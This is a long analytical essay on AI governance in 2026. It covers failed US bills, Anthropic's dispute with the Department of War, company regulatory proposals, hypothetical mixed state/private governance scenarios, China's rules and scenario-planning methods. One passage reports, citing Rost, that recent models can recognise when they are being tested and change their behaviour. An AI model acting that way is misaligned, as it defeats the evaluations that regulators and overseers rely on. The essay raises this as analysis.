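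The threat of a federal law rose and fell within three weeks in September 2026. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that the summer's security breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, had led some politicians and technology leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

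By 16 September, Everett and Gold thought the chance of congressional action before the November elections was almost gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

That same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, tried to pass a different bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Unlike SB 53, this bill would have let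 a public body write the standards, which would place it almost entirely on the state scale.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Because the Senate did not vote, the objection does not show how many senators opposed compulsory reviews. Cruz was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with senators from both parties, and another Republican, Josh Hawley, wanted compulsory testing before release.

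Six companies signed the Accord with the president on the day that Cruz blocked the bill. Pressure from Congress doesn't easily explain the timing, because the immediate threat was fading, although a law after the elections remained possible. The White House also had its own influence over the companies. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies that liked this approach had a reason to make it look successful.

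The Accord may also have helped to forestall a law. Speaking to reporters after the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". His remarks show how politicians can use self-regulation as an argument against legislation, but he might have opposed a bill even without the Accord, so it is unclear how much difference it made.

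The companies' caution may also be aimed at investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time. But Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who supported Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for record stock market listings would put restraint ahead of profit.

The failure of a government plan sometimes leads to more private governance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began planning their own standards body after the plan for one with federal oversight failed. The objection implies the opposite, although the companies would still have preferred government involvement.

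### Anthropic's limits on military use

In early 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, pushed Anthropic towards less restraint, whereas the objection assumes that states push companies towards more. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the dates recorded in a later court opinion.

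- In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts.
- On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

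Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

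The majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply chain risk. The California ruling remained in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). By then, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

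Anthropic kept both limits even though it lost a large customer and the government was trying to punish it, so fear of the state cannot explain the decision. Commercial motives might explain some of it, since the refusal may have pleased staff and other customers, but Anthropic could not have known in February that its revenue would keep growing.

The limits had little effect on what the military could do, however, because OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the department without the constraints Anthropic had sought. The appeals court's decision may also discourage other companies from setting similar limits, because the government can now cite a model's restrictions as a reason to exclude it.

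Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's demand. Within three days the company had given up one costly commitment and refused to give up another. The two decisions dealt with different dangers, since the safety policy covered developing and releasing powerful models and the contract dispute was about what a customer could do with one. A single self-governance score for Anthropic that week would have had to average the two decisions.

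### The request to pause cryptography research

The December 2026 reports about cryptography describe pressure towards more caution, which is the usual direction. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration then asked the companies to pause this work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. Some officials feared that China could steal the results.

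On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

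Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if another part of the administration made the request, or if the agency and the companies understood the same conversation differently.

If VandeHei's account is right, the companies shared the problem with the government before officials asked them to stop anything, which the shadow of hierarchy does not explain well. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to act, since a leak could have harmed them and their customers along with everyone else. The government's influence is clearer in what came next, but the joint statement does not show which restrictions the companies would have chosen without that influence.

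VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The column names no sources for this. If the claim is correct, officials may have caused some delays that seemed voluntary, and the table at the start understates state pressure in 2026. Secret intervention is also hard to place on a scale of state governance because, although it may be powerful, outsiders cannot tell what it requires, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

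### What companies ask governments for

The largest AI developers repeatedly asked for legislation in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they regulated themselves mainly to avoid it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposed a federal law based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. The law would require companies to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year, with enforceable consequences for noncompliance.

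OpenAI also wanted Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with more money and staff. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline for an evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, which would prevent California or New York from imposing stricter rules. OpenAI was therefore asking for strong rules on disclosure and verification while keeping the decision on release for itself.

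In July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a plan. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took these appeals as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or one another in an unregulated race.

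Companies may also call for regulation out of self-interest. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Expensive audits and licences would burden a small competitor more than Anthropic. A company also risks little by calling for a law when Congress seems unlikely to pass one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' proposals and found plenty of variety but few clear rules.

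Even so, these requests suggest that the objection combines two kinds of dependence. A company may need the threat of a law before it will take any care at all, or it may be willing to take care but need a law to stop less careful rivals from taking its business. Amodei's argument that only a legal mandate can ensure "universal compliance" concerns the second kind, as do the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that depend on what competitors do. A company with the second kind of dependence would relax its precautions when a careless rival caught up, rather than as soon as a bill failed, and that might happen months later or never.

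### How much nine events can show

In five of the seven table rows with a clear answer, company commitments moved in the same direction as state pressure. If the two were unrelated and each row had an even chance of matching, at least five of the seven would match about 23 per cent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence of a link.

The result also depends on small judgements about when pressure was rising, and the choice of which government to watch can affect it more than the companies' conduct does. If February 2026 counts as rising pressure, because SB 53 had just taken effect, only four rows match, and at least that many would match by chance half the time. If January 2025 counts as rising pressure, because of the Seoul deadline and the coming EU duties, six rows match, and the probability of at least that many matching by chance falls to about 6 per cent.

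The calculation is also too generous because it treats the rows as separate tests, although the same few companies appear in nearly all of them and Anthropic alone accounts for both rows in February 2026. More capable models could also push states and companies in the same direction without either influencing the other. The break-ins of summer 2026 alarmed senators and embarrassed OpenAI, so each would probably have acted regardless of the other.

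The most useful test would be a period in which no important government was enforcing or preparing an AI law, but there has been no such period since companies began making these commitments. When the US federal government pulled back, the EU and California were moving ahead with AI laws. The record therefore cannot show how much restraint companies would keep if the threat of regulation disappeared everywhere.

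Companies facing the same state pressure have responded differently. Meta and OpenAI were subject to the same EU law, but only OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. The Department of War wanted the same terms from all its AI suppliers, and Anthropic refused them while OpenAI reached a deal. State pressure alone cannot explain these differences, so something else must also affect how companies govern themselves. These comparisons do not show how much of that self-governance follows state pressure.

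## Weak states with strong private governance, and the reverse

Companies facing the same law have behaved differently, so private governance can be strong while state governance is weak, or the reverse, at least for a while. Planning for either case requires working out how it would operate from day to day. The table sketches how both might look in the early 2030s.

| | Weak state, strong private governance | Strong state, weak private governance |
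|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | Certifiers, standards bodies, insurers and cloud platforms | A regulator, under a statute |
| Who checks? | Auditors whom the developer cannot dismiss | Government examiners and the verifiers they accredit |
| What does a breach cost? | The certificate, and with it insurance, hosting and large customers | A fine, or an order to stop |
| What could bring it about? | A deadlocked legislature, and customers who have suffered AI accidents | A disaster, or a government that treats AI as a security matter |
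| What could end it? | A careless outsider, a disaster, or a law that takes over the private rules | Rules that fall behind the technology, or companies that build serious safety teams |

Neither scenario fully exists. The United States has little federal AI law, but its private rules are also too weak to count as strong private governance. China comes closest to the reverse, a strong state with weak private governance.

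### What private bodies could do

RAND, an American research institute, has studied how private bodies might fill gaps left by governments. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and observed five tabletop exercises, in which people talk their way through an imaginary crisis. They propose three roles:

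- **Managing technical risks.** Frontier developers, cloud providers and businesses that use AI for high-risk work would each have a separate AI risk team, a formal route for passing warnings upwards and a written safety case. A smaller business would name a responsible executive, list its uses of AI, sort them by risk and let staff override the system in important decisions.
- **Rewarding safety.** Large buyers, investors, insurers and industry groups would include safety in their purchasing rules, investment checks and audits.
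- **Keeping society stable.** Employers, unions, charities and community groups would help workers to retrain and give the public reliable information about AI.

Cibralic and colleagues consider these steps feasible under existing laws and market conditions. It is less clear whether a company would take them if its rivals did not. *Beyond Regulation*, a response to RAND's argument, agrees that governments move too slowly but objects that the plan relies too heavily on voluntary rules and on risk teams at the businesses that use AI. The objection about risk teams is reasonable, because a hospital's risk team can stop doctors from relying on a bad answer but cannot repair the model or find out what the developer's unreleased models can do.

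The third role covers problems that no certifier could handle. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 RAND games about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. People from government, business and civil society played them between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that such AI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. Certifiers cannot raise taxes or pay unemployment benefit, so private governance could keep models safe and still lose public support over job losses.

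The games are better evidence of what informed people worry about than of what they would do, because no player had a real company's money at stake. Girven describes the format as a two-hour exercise and counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at about 13 players a session.

### How much state the private proposals need

The best-developed plan for private governance, proposed by Ball, begins with a statute creating a commission to license several private regulators. Each regulator would write its own standards, certify the developers that chose it and audit them once a year. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, but not if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a model escaped while the developer was using it internally.

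Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores breaches, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Suppose five developers share a regulator, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of an accident that would cost the regulator its licence. Each developer has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing its protection that year, mostly because of the other four. A careful developer would therefore want a strict regulator with careful clients. But the commission might hesitate to expose half an industry to lawsuits at once, and Ball admits the power is a blunt instrument.

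Ball's plan needs both a commission and courts that developers fear. If lawsuits posed no threat, no developer would opt in to get protection from them. A very weak state therefore could not support this kind of private governance.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) proposes relying on voluntary standards that companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups write together, as was done for the internet and mobile networks. A standard might specify how to test a model or how a company should organise its risk management. Mueller and Yoo call this approach "second-best" because the better option, a regulator that is expert, fast, cheap and democratic, exists only in theory. They argue that standards draw on more expertise than ordinary regulation, adapt faster and cross borders more easily. They accept that nobody has to follow a standard and that industry may capture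 the process, and propose careful institutional design and government support to limit both problems.

The internet's example makes private governance of AI look easier than it is. Networking standards need no outside penalty, because a device that ignores one cannot connect to other devices and its maker suffers immediately. But a model works just as well if it ignores a safety standard, and customers who dislike refusals may prefer it. Safety standards therefore need a penalty from outside, such as a lost contract or an insurance exclusion.

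All three proposals give the state a role. The "weak" state in this scenario has few rules on AI, but it still has courts, contract law and police.

### A dangerous discovery with a rival close behind

An invented example shows how this world might cope under pressure. Alder, a frontier developer, discovers during testing that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of water treatment plants without human help. Reliable safeguards will take five months to build, but Birch, a rival that has joined no agreement, will have an equally capable model in three months. No law requires either company to delay release.

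Alder's testers report to a risk team that can go straight to the board. Under its certifier's rules, Alder must disclose the result and hold the model back until an auditor approves the safeguards. A five-month delay will cost Alder $200 million a month plus $600 million in business lost to Birch, for a total of $1.6 billion. If Alder releases the model anyway, it will lose its certificate and $2.5 billion from customers who insist on one, so it waits. If those customers were worth only $1 billion, breaking the rule would cost Alder less than waiting.

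Under Ball's plan, an auditor who visited in January might not return until the following January, long after both companies had released their models, so the certifier needs to hear about the discovery at once, either from Alder or through continuous monitoring. Ball expects private regulators to use AI for such monitoring.

Alder's insurer hears about the result because the policy requires Alder to report any serious change in risk. The insurer refuses to cover the model until the auditor approves it. The insurer also covers several water companies, so it presses Alder to warn the makers of the control software.

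The cloud provider that hosts Alder's models has more influence over Birch, because Birch also rents computing power from it. After Alder shares its warning, the provider demands an independent test before it will host Birch's model. Birch can make its model safer or look for another provider. If every large provider imposed the same condition, Birch could not avoid it by switching between them, but providers that agreed on the condition together could risk violating competition law.

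Birch's response depends on how it makes money. If it hopes to sell to banks and hospitals, it will eventually need a certificate and may get one now. If it owns its data centres and plans to publish the model's weights, it can ignore the customers, the insurer and the cloud provider. Anyone can then download the model three months after Alder's discovery.

Even in that case, Alder's delay is useful. Suppose the software makers can repair a quarter of the plants each month. When Birch publishes its model, three quarters of the plants are protected against the flaws that Alder found. If Alder had released its model immediately, all of them would have been exposed. Birch's model may find other flaws, so the real benefit could be smaller. Alder's last two months of waiting achieve much less, because attackers can already use Birch's model. This fits Anthropic's argument that one company's pause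 loses value when careless rivals continue, but a company that is three months ahead still has a good reason to delay its release for those three months.

### Outsiders, voters and corporate power

Birch shows the limits of private governance over companies that do not want to take part. Real developers also vary widely in how much care they take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers graded nine developers, gave Anthropic a C+ and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Ball suggests that open-weight developers could have their own private regulator, with standards suited to models that anyone can modify. Such a regulator might attract a company that wanted protection from American lawsuits, but a foreign company with few American customers, or one with little money to lose, would have less reason to join. Private bodies can make it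 expensive to stay outside the agreements, but only a law can forbid it, and a law in one country may not reach a developer in another.

A second objection is that nobody elected the certifier, and the people who drink the water had no say in how much risk Alder could take with it. To test this objection, we can use the ratings in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which rates six arrangements for governing AI on six qualities, from strong to failing. An arrangement is legitimate if it gives the people it affects public reasons they could reasonably accept. A separate quality, non-domination, depends on whether those people can effectively challenge a decision. Rost includes the voluntary commitments of frontier developers because they actually govern the most capable AI, and considers their institutional design the weakest of the six.

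A certifier could become more legitimate by publishing its reasons and giving outsiders seats on its committees, as Mueller and Yoo want standards bodies to do. Residents still could not overrule it. State involvement does not guarantee legitimacy either. Rost rates the software that some American courts use in sentencing as strained on both qualities. In the leading case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a program whose method it could not verify, though it restricted how they could use it. American regulation of medical AI does better, partly because the Food and Drug Administration holds public committee meetings and can withdraw a product. Rost made all the ratings alone and warns that six cases cannot show whether powerful AI or poor institutional design causes the strain.

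This world is plausible, though the certifiers' lack of a mandate is a reason to dislike it. They could govern AI for years without one while things went well, but after a disaster the public would challenge their right to decide. AI companies may already expect such a reaction. In October, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that leading developers were running military-style war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt.

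Private governance could also give large companies more power. A private regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies it would regulate. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. The rules are sensible, but the public commission would have to enforce them.

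A strong state would have a similar problem. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about industry's influence on government policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak regulation or none. Corporate power is therefore a poor reason to prefer one mixed world to the other unless the regulator has its own money and expertise.

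### The same discovery under a strict regulator

In the reverse case, the state has strong powers and companies do little that the law does not require. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has published a blueprint for the state's part. Under it, the government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers, punish breaches and issue emergency orders that a court would promptly review. It would also accredit and supervise private verifiers while remaining the central authority.

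If Alder reports its discovery, this regulator can do more than any certifier. It orders Alder to hold the model back and Birch to run the same test, and it forbids both companies from releasing their models until their safeguards work. Alder still loses $200 million a month, but it no longer loses customers to Birch, so the delay costs $1 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Birch cannot avoid the order by changing cloud providers, and it would break the law by publishing its weights.

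However, Alder may never make the discovery. The law lists tests for help with biological weapons and a set of standard hacking exercises, none of which involves a water plant. Alder runs the listed tests and the model passes. An engineer notices the model probing water-control software during unrelated work, but Alder has no risk team to tell, and the engineer's manager has a release date to meet. The insurer sees a valid licence and charges Alder and Birch the same premium, and the cloud provider checks only the licence number. Three months later Birch's model passes the same tests, and the regulator learns what both models can do only when someone attacks a water company.

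Real regulators would depend on developers in much the same way. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that detection currently relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Industry policies also lack a consistent approach to raising the alarm. Full access to a company's documents and models would help a regulator, but not enough. It would not provide results from tests that nobody thought to run, and Rost notes that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve.

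The law can require companies to have a risk team. It can specify the team's size, give it direct access to the board and protect employees who take their concerns to the regulator. In the episode, that protection might be enough, because the engineer could report the water-control incident without going through a manager. It is much harder to write a law that makes a team look for dangers nobody has listed, or makes executives listen when the team finds one.

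The regulator could also run its own tests, if it had the staff. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that a government needs years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so it cannot wait until such AI exists to start. A June 2026 critique from the Institute for Security and Technology describes the duties listed in OpenAI's proposed federal law as a sequence with prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. A legislature could pass such a law in a month, years before anyone could enforce it.

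During that wait, a series of reasonable steps can turn compliance into paperwork. An examiner cannot see whether engineers are being careful, so she asks for a record of every test. The company gives the record-keeping to a compliance department because its engineers are expensive. The examiner has dozens of files to read, so she only checks that each one is complete. A company that runs a difficult test and records a worrying result then faces more questions than one that passes an easy test, so companies learn to choose easy tests.

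Surprise inspections would help, as would lighter penalties for companies that report their own problems. But a world with weak private governance has no equivalent of the inspectors the American nuclear industry sends to its own plants.

This world could look safe for a long time because every file would be in order. It might end with a serious accident that exposed the files as poor evidence of safety, or companies might change gradually. If the regulator began to ask questions that only a capable risk team could answer, developers would have to build such teams, and some of the teams might start to examine risks beyond those the law required them to assess.

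### Is China an example?

China has stronger rules on releasing AI than the United States, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The paper also complicates many outsiders' assumption that Chinese companies do little on their own initiative.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI models and pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public, if the models can influence opinion or mobilise people. Companies must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate or violate individual rights. A recommended technical standard from 2025 lists 31 types of risk and gives specific criteria for testing.

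Zhang and colleagues find that these measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Official guidance discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. A Chinese version of Alder would face a compulsory review before release, but the reviewers might never ask about water plants. On the four questions used to measure strength, China's state governance scores well for coverage and pre-release checks, but its requirements are much weaker for catastrophic risks.

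Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made commitments in December 2024, promising to assess safety before release and to keep testing models throughout their use. An updated version in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or self-replicate, but has not published the results. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from one model's training data.

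The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI went further in a July 2025 framework. It sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and more oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on developing or releasing a model. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework resembles a frontier safety policy, but it is a template for developers to adopt and binds none of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, lists 12 developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

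The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F |
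| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese developers failed on risk assessment, yet Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms. This would make sense if companies put their effort where the law is strict. The evidence is weak, though, because DeepSeek works under the same law and scored lower, and a company may have failed on risk assessment partly because it did not publish tests it had run.

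By these grades, weak self-governance is not specific to China. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher overall than xAI, and Mistral came last although the EU's AI Act applies in its home country. Chinese self-governance looks weaker than that of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but similar to that of the other companies.

It is also difficult to say how private the Chinese commitments are. A state-backed industry alliance organised the 2024 promises, so companies may have signed because officials expected them to. American companies signed their 2023 promises at the White House, but they could expect to risk less by refusing a president than a Chinese company risks by disappointing the authorities. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risk. That would strengthen the state's rules where they are weakest, but it would strengthen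 private governance only if companies wrote policies that went beyond the minimum.

### When both sides gain

Companies can govern themselves well without the state retreating, although the two mixed worlds can suggest otherwise. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) rejects the similar idea that companies gain power only where the state retreats. It sorts relations between states and AI companies into four modes, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. These modes describe power, but each has an equivalent for governance.

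| Mode | An example for power | An equivalent for governance |
|---|---|---|
| The state strengthens companies | Subsidies, or priority access to chips | A statute that gives a safety certificate legal value |
| The state weakens companies | Antitrust cases and heavy fines | Excluding a supplier that limits military use, as happened to Anthropic |
| Companies strengthen the state | Military and surveillance tools | Test results that show a regulator what to require |
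| Companies weaken the state | Threats to move abroad | A modest voluntary programme that forestalls a law |

The state can strengthen private governance without writing safety rules. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026), for example, proposes requiring insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters. A company's power and its self-governance can also move in opposite directions, since a heavy fine leaves the company poorer but may persuade it to test more carefully.

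Alder and the regulator could both gain from the water-plant episode. Suppose Alder has a good risk team and gives the regulator its new test. The regulator makes the test compulsory, so the law now covers a danger it had missed. Birch has to comply, which saves Alder $600 million and means that a strict decision by its risk team will cost less next time. Governance is now stronger on both scales, so the world is no longer mixed.

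Singh and Reuel draw their examples mainly from the United States, the EU and China, and they leave out cases in which states and companies have no effect on each other. Those cases would best show whether the two scales can move independently, so the framework explains how the scales might be linked but not how often they are.

### What a government would do differently

A government that knew which mixed world it was in would make several different choices.

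| Decision | Weak state, strong private governance | Strong state, weak private governance |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency law | Apply the certifiers' rules to outsiders such as Birch | Require risk teams that can stop a release, and protect staff who report dangers |
| Public spending | A small office that audits the certifiers | A large team of testers, hired years in advance |
| Competition law | Allow agreements on safety, and watch for attempts to exclude rivals | Fewer exemptions, because the regulator already sets common rules |
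| Advice to hospitals | Ask who certified the model and what the developer would lose by cheating | Ask for evidence beyond the tests the licence required |

After an accident, a legislature has little time to choose an emergency law. Where the state is weak but private governance is strong, legislators could copy a private standard that auditors already know how to check. Writing a new one would take longer and might produce a weaker rule. Where the state is strong but private governance is weak, there is no good private standard to copy, and another list of compulsory tests would add paperwork without revealing what the companies had missed.

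The effect of Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits would also depend on the certifiers. It would reward developers for submitting to strict ones, but if the only available certifiers just check that files are complete, it would remove one of the few remaining reasons for a developer to look for dangers that the law does not list.

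## How to test whether a separate axis is justified

A government would make different choices in the two mixed worlds, but an extra axis takes time to build and makes scenarios harder to follow, so not every project needs one. A scenario writer can decide whether to add one by answering four questions.

1. With the law held fixed, could private governance plausibly be either strong or weak?
2. Would the difference change the outcomes that the project is about?
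3. Would it change what the project's readers ought to do?
4. Can anyone measure private governance well enough to tell which future is arriving?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the axis adds nothing useful. If only the fourth answer is no, the axis can still draw attention to a neglected future, but planners will have trouble noticing when that future begins.

### Companies under the same law

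The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a quick way to answer the first question. It scores companies on the American grade scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The five American developers face broadly the same federal law, yet their scores range from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. That gap is almost twice the gap between the American average (1.78) and the Chinese average (0.74). Some American companies' scores also moved in opposite directions after the Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with Meta rising from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI falling from 1.17 to 0.65.

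Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the July results as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. If so, private governance weakened without a corresponding change in the law.

But a scenario axis describes the whole industry in a future year, and the law might still determine the industry's average even if individual companies differ from it. The record since 2023 is too short to rule this out. A planner can instead ask experts how likely strong private governance is if the law is strong, and how likely it is if the law is weak. Answers of 100 and 0 per cent would mean that the new axis only repeats the old one. Less extreme answers would mean that private governance could be strong while the law is weak, or the reverse.

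### Outcomes and decisions

Private governance could vary a great deal without affecting the outcomes a project is concerned with. One way to check is the Forecasting Research Institute's "value of information" measure. The Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that might change estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their forecast. An event scores well only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially.

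The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13 per cent. These scores came from eight people answering quickly, so they cannot settle how much such restrictions matter, but they are a reason not to add a governance factor just because people often discuss it.

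A scenario team could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose the law is weak, and forecasters put the chance of a major AI accident by 2032 at 10 per cent if private governance is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. If they give strong private governance a 40 per cent chance, their overall forecast is 22 per cent. Learning that private governance was strong would lower the forecast by 12 points, and learning that it was weak would raise it by 8, for an average change of 9.6 points. If they gave strong private governance only a 10 per cent chance, the average change would be 3.6 points. If they expected accidents to be equally likely either way, the average change would be zero and the axis would fail the test.

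There is some direct evidence that developers' care affects their products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and found wide differences in how cheaply an attacker could break their safeguards.

*The Futures Toolkit* describes an exercise for testing decisions called policy stress-testing, which takes up to two hours. Each group takes one scenario, imagines living in it, and rates every policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. To test whether private governance needs its own axis, a team would compare two scenarios in which the law is weak and only private governance differs. The ratings below are invented.

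| Policy option | Private governance strong | Private governance weak |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report serious incidents | Robust | Robust |
| Protect certified developers from some lawsuits | Robust | Modify |
| Hire a large public team to test models | Redundant | Robust |

Incident reports are useful in both futures, but the value of the other two options depends on how good the private auditors and certifiers are. If all of a team's options were like the one in the first row, the team could leave the axis out and still give the same advice.

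### What it costs to leave the axis out

The next question is whether the better decisions are worth the extra work. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose each kind of governance has a 50% chance of being strong. Correlation measures how closely the two match, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree.

If law and private governance are each equally likely to be strong or weak, the correlation between them equals the experts' estimate of the chance of strong private governance under strong law minus their estimate under weak law. At a correlation of 0.8, those estimates are 90 and 10 per cent, and the two mixed worlds, in which only one of the two factors is strong, have a combined probability of 0.10. At a correlation of 0.2, the estimates are 60 and 40 per cent, and the mixed worlds have a combined probability of 0.40. If planning for the wrong world causes a loss of 100,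 ignoring the mixed worlds causes an average loss of 10 in the first case and 40 in the second.

However, a separate axis also adds work. Each axis with two values doubles the number of combinations, so a sixth axis raises it from 32 to 64. The work grows more slowly if planners compare outcomes in pairs and discard incompatible combinations, as the Government Office for Science did. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives a formula for the number of comparisons, by which five axes need 40 and six need 60. According to *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022), the method usually removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations.

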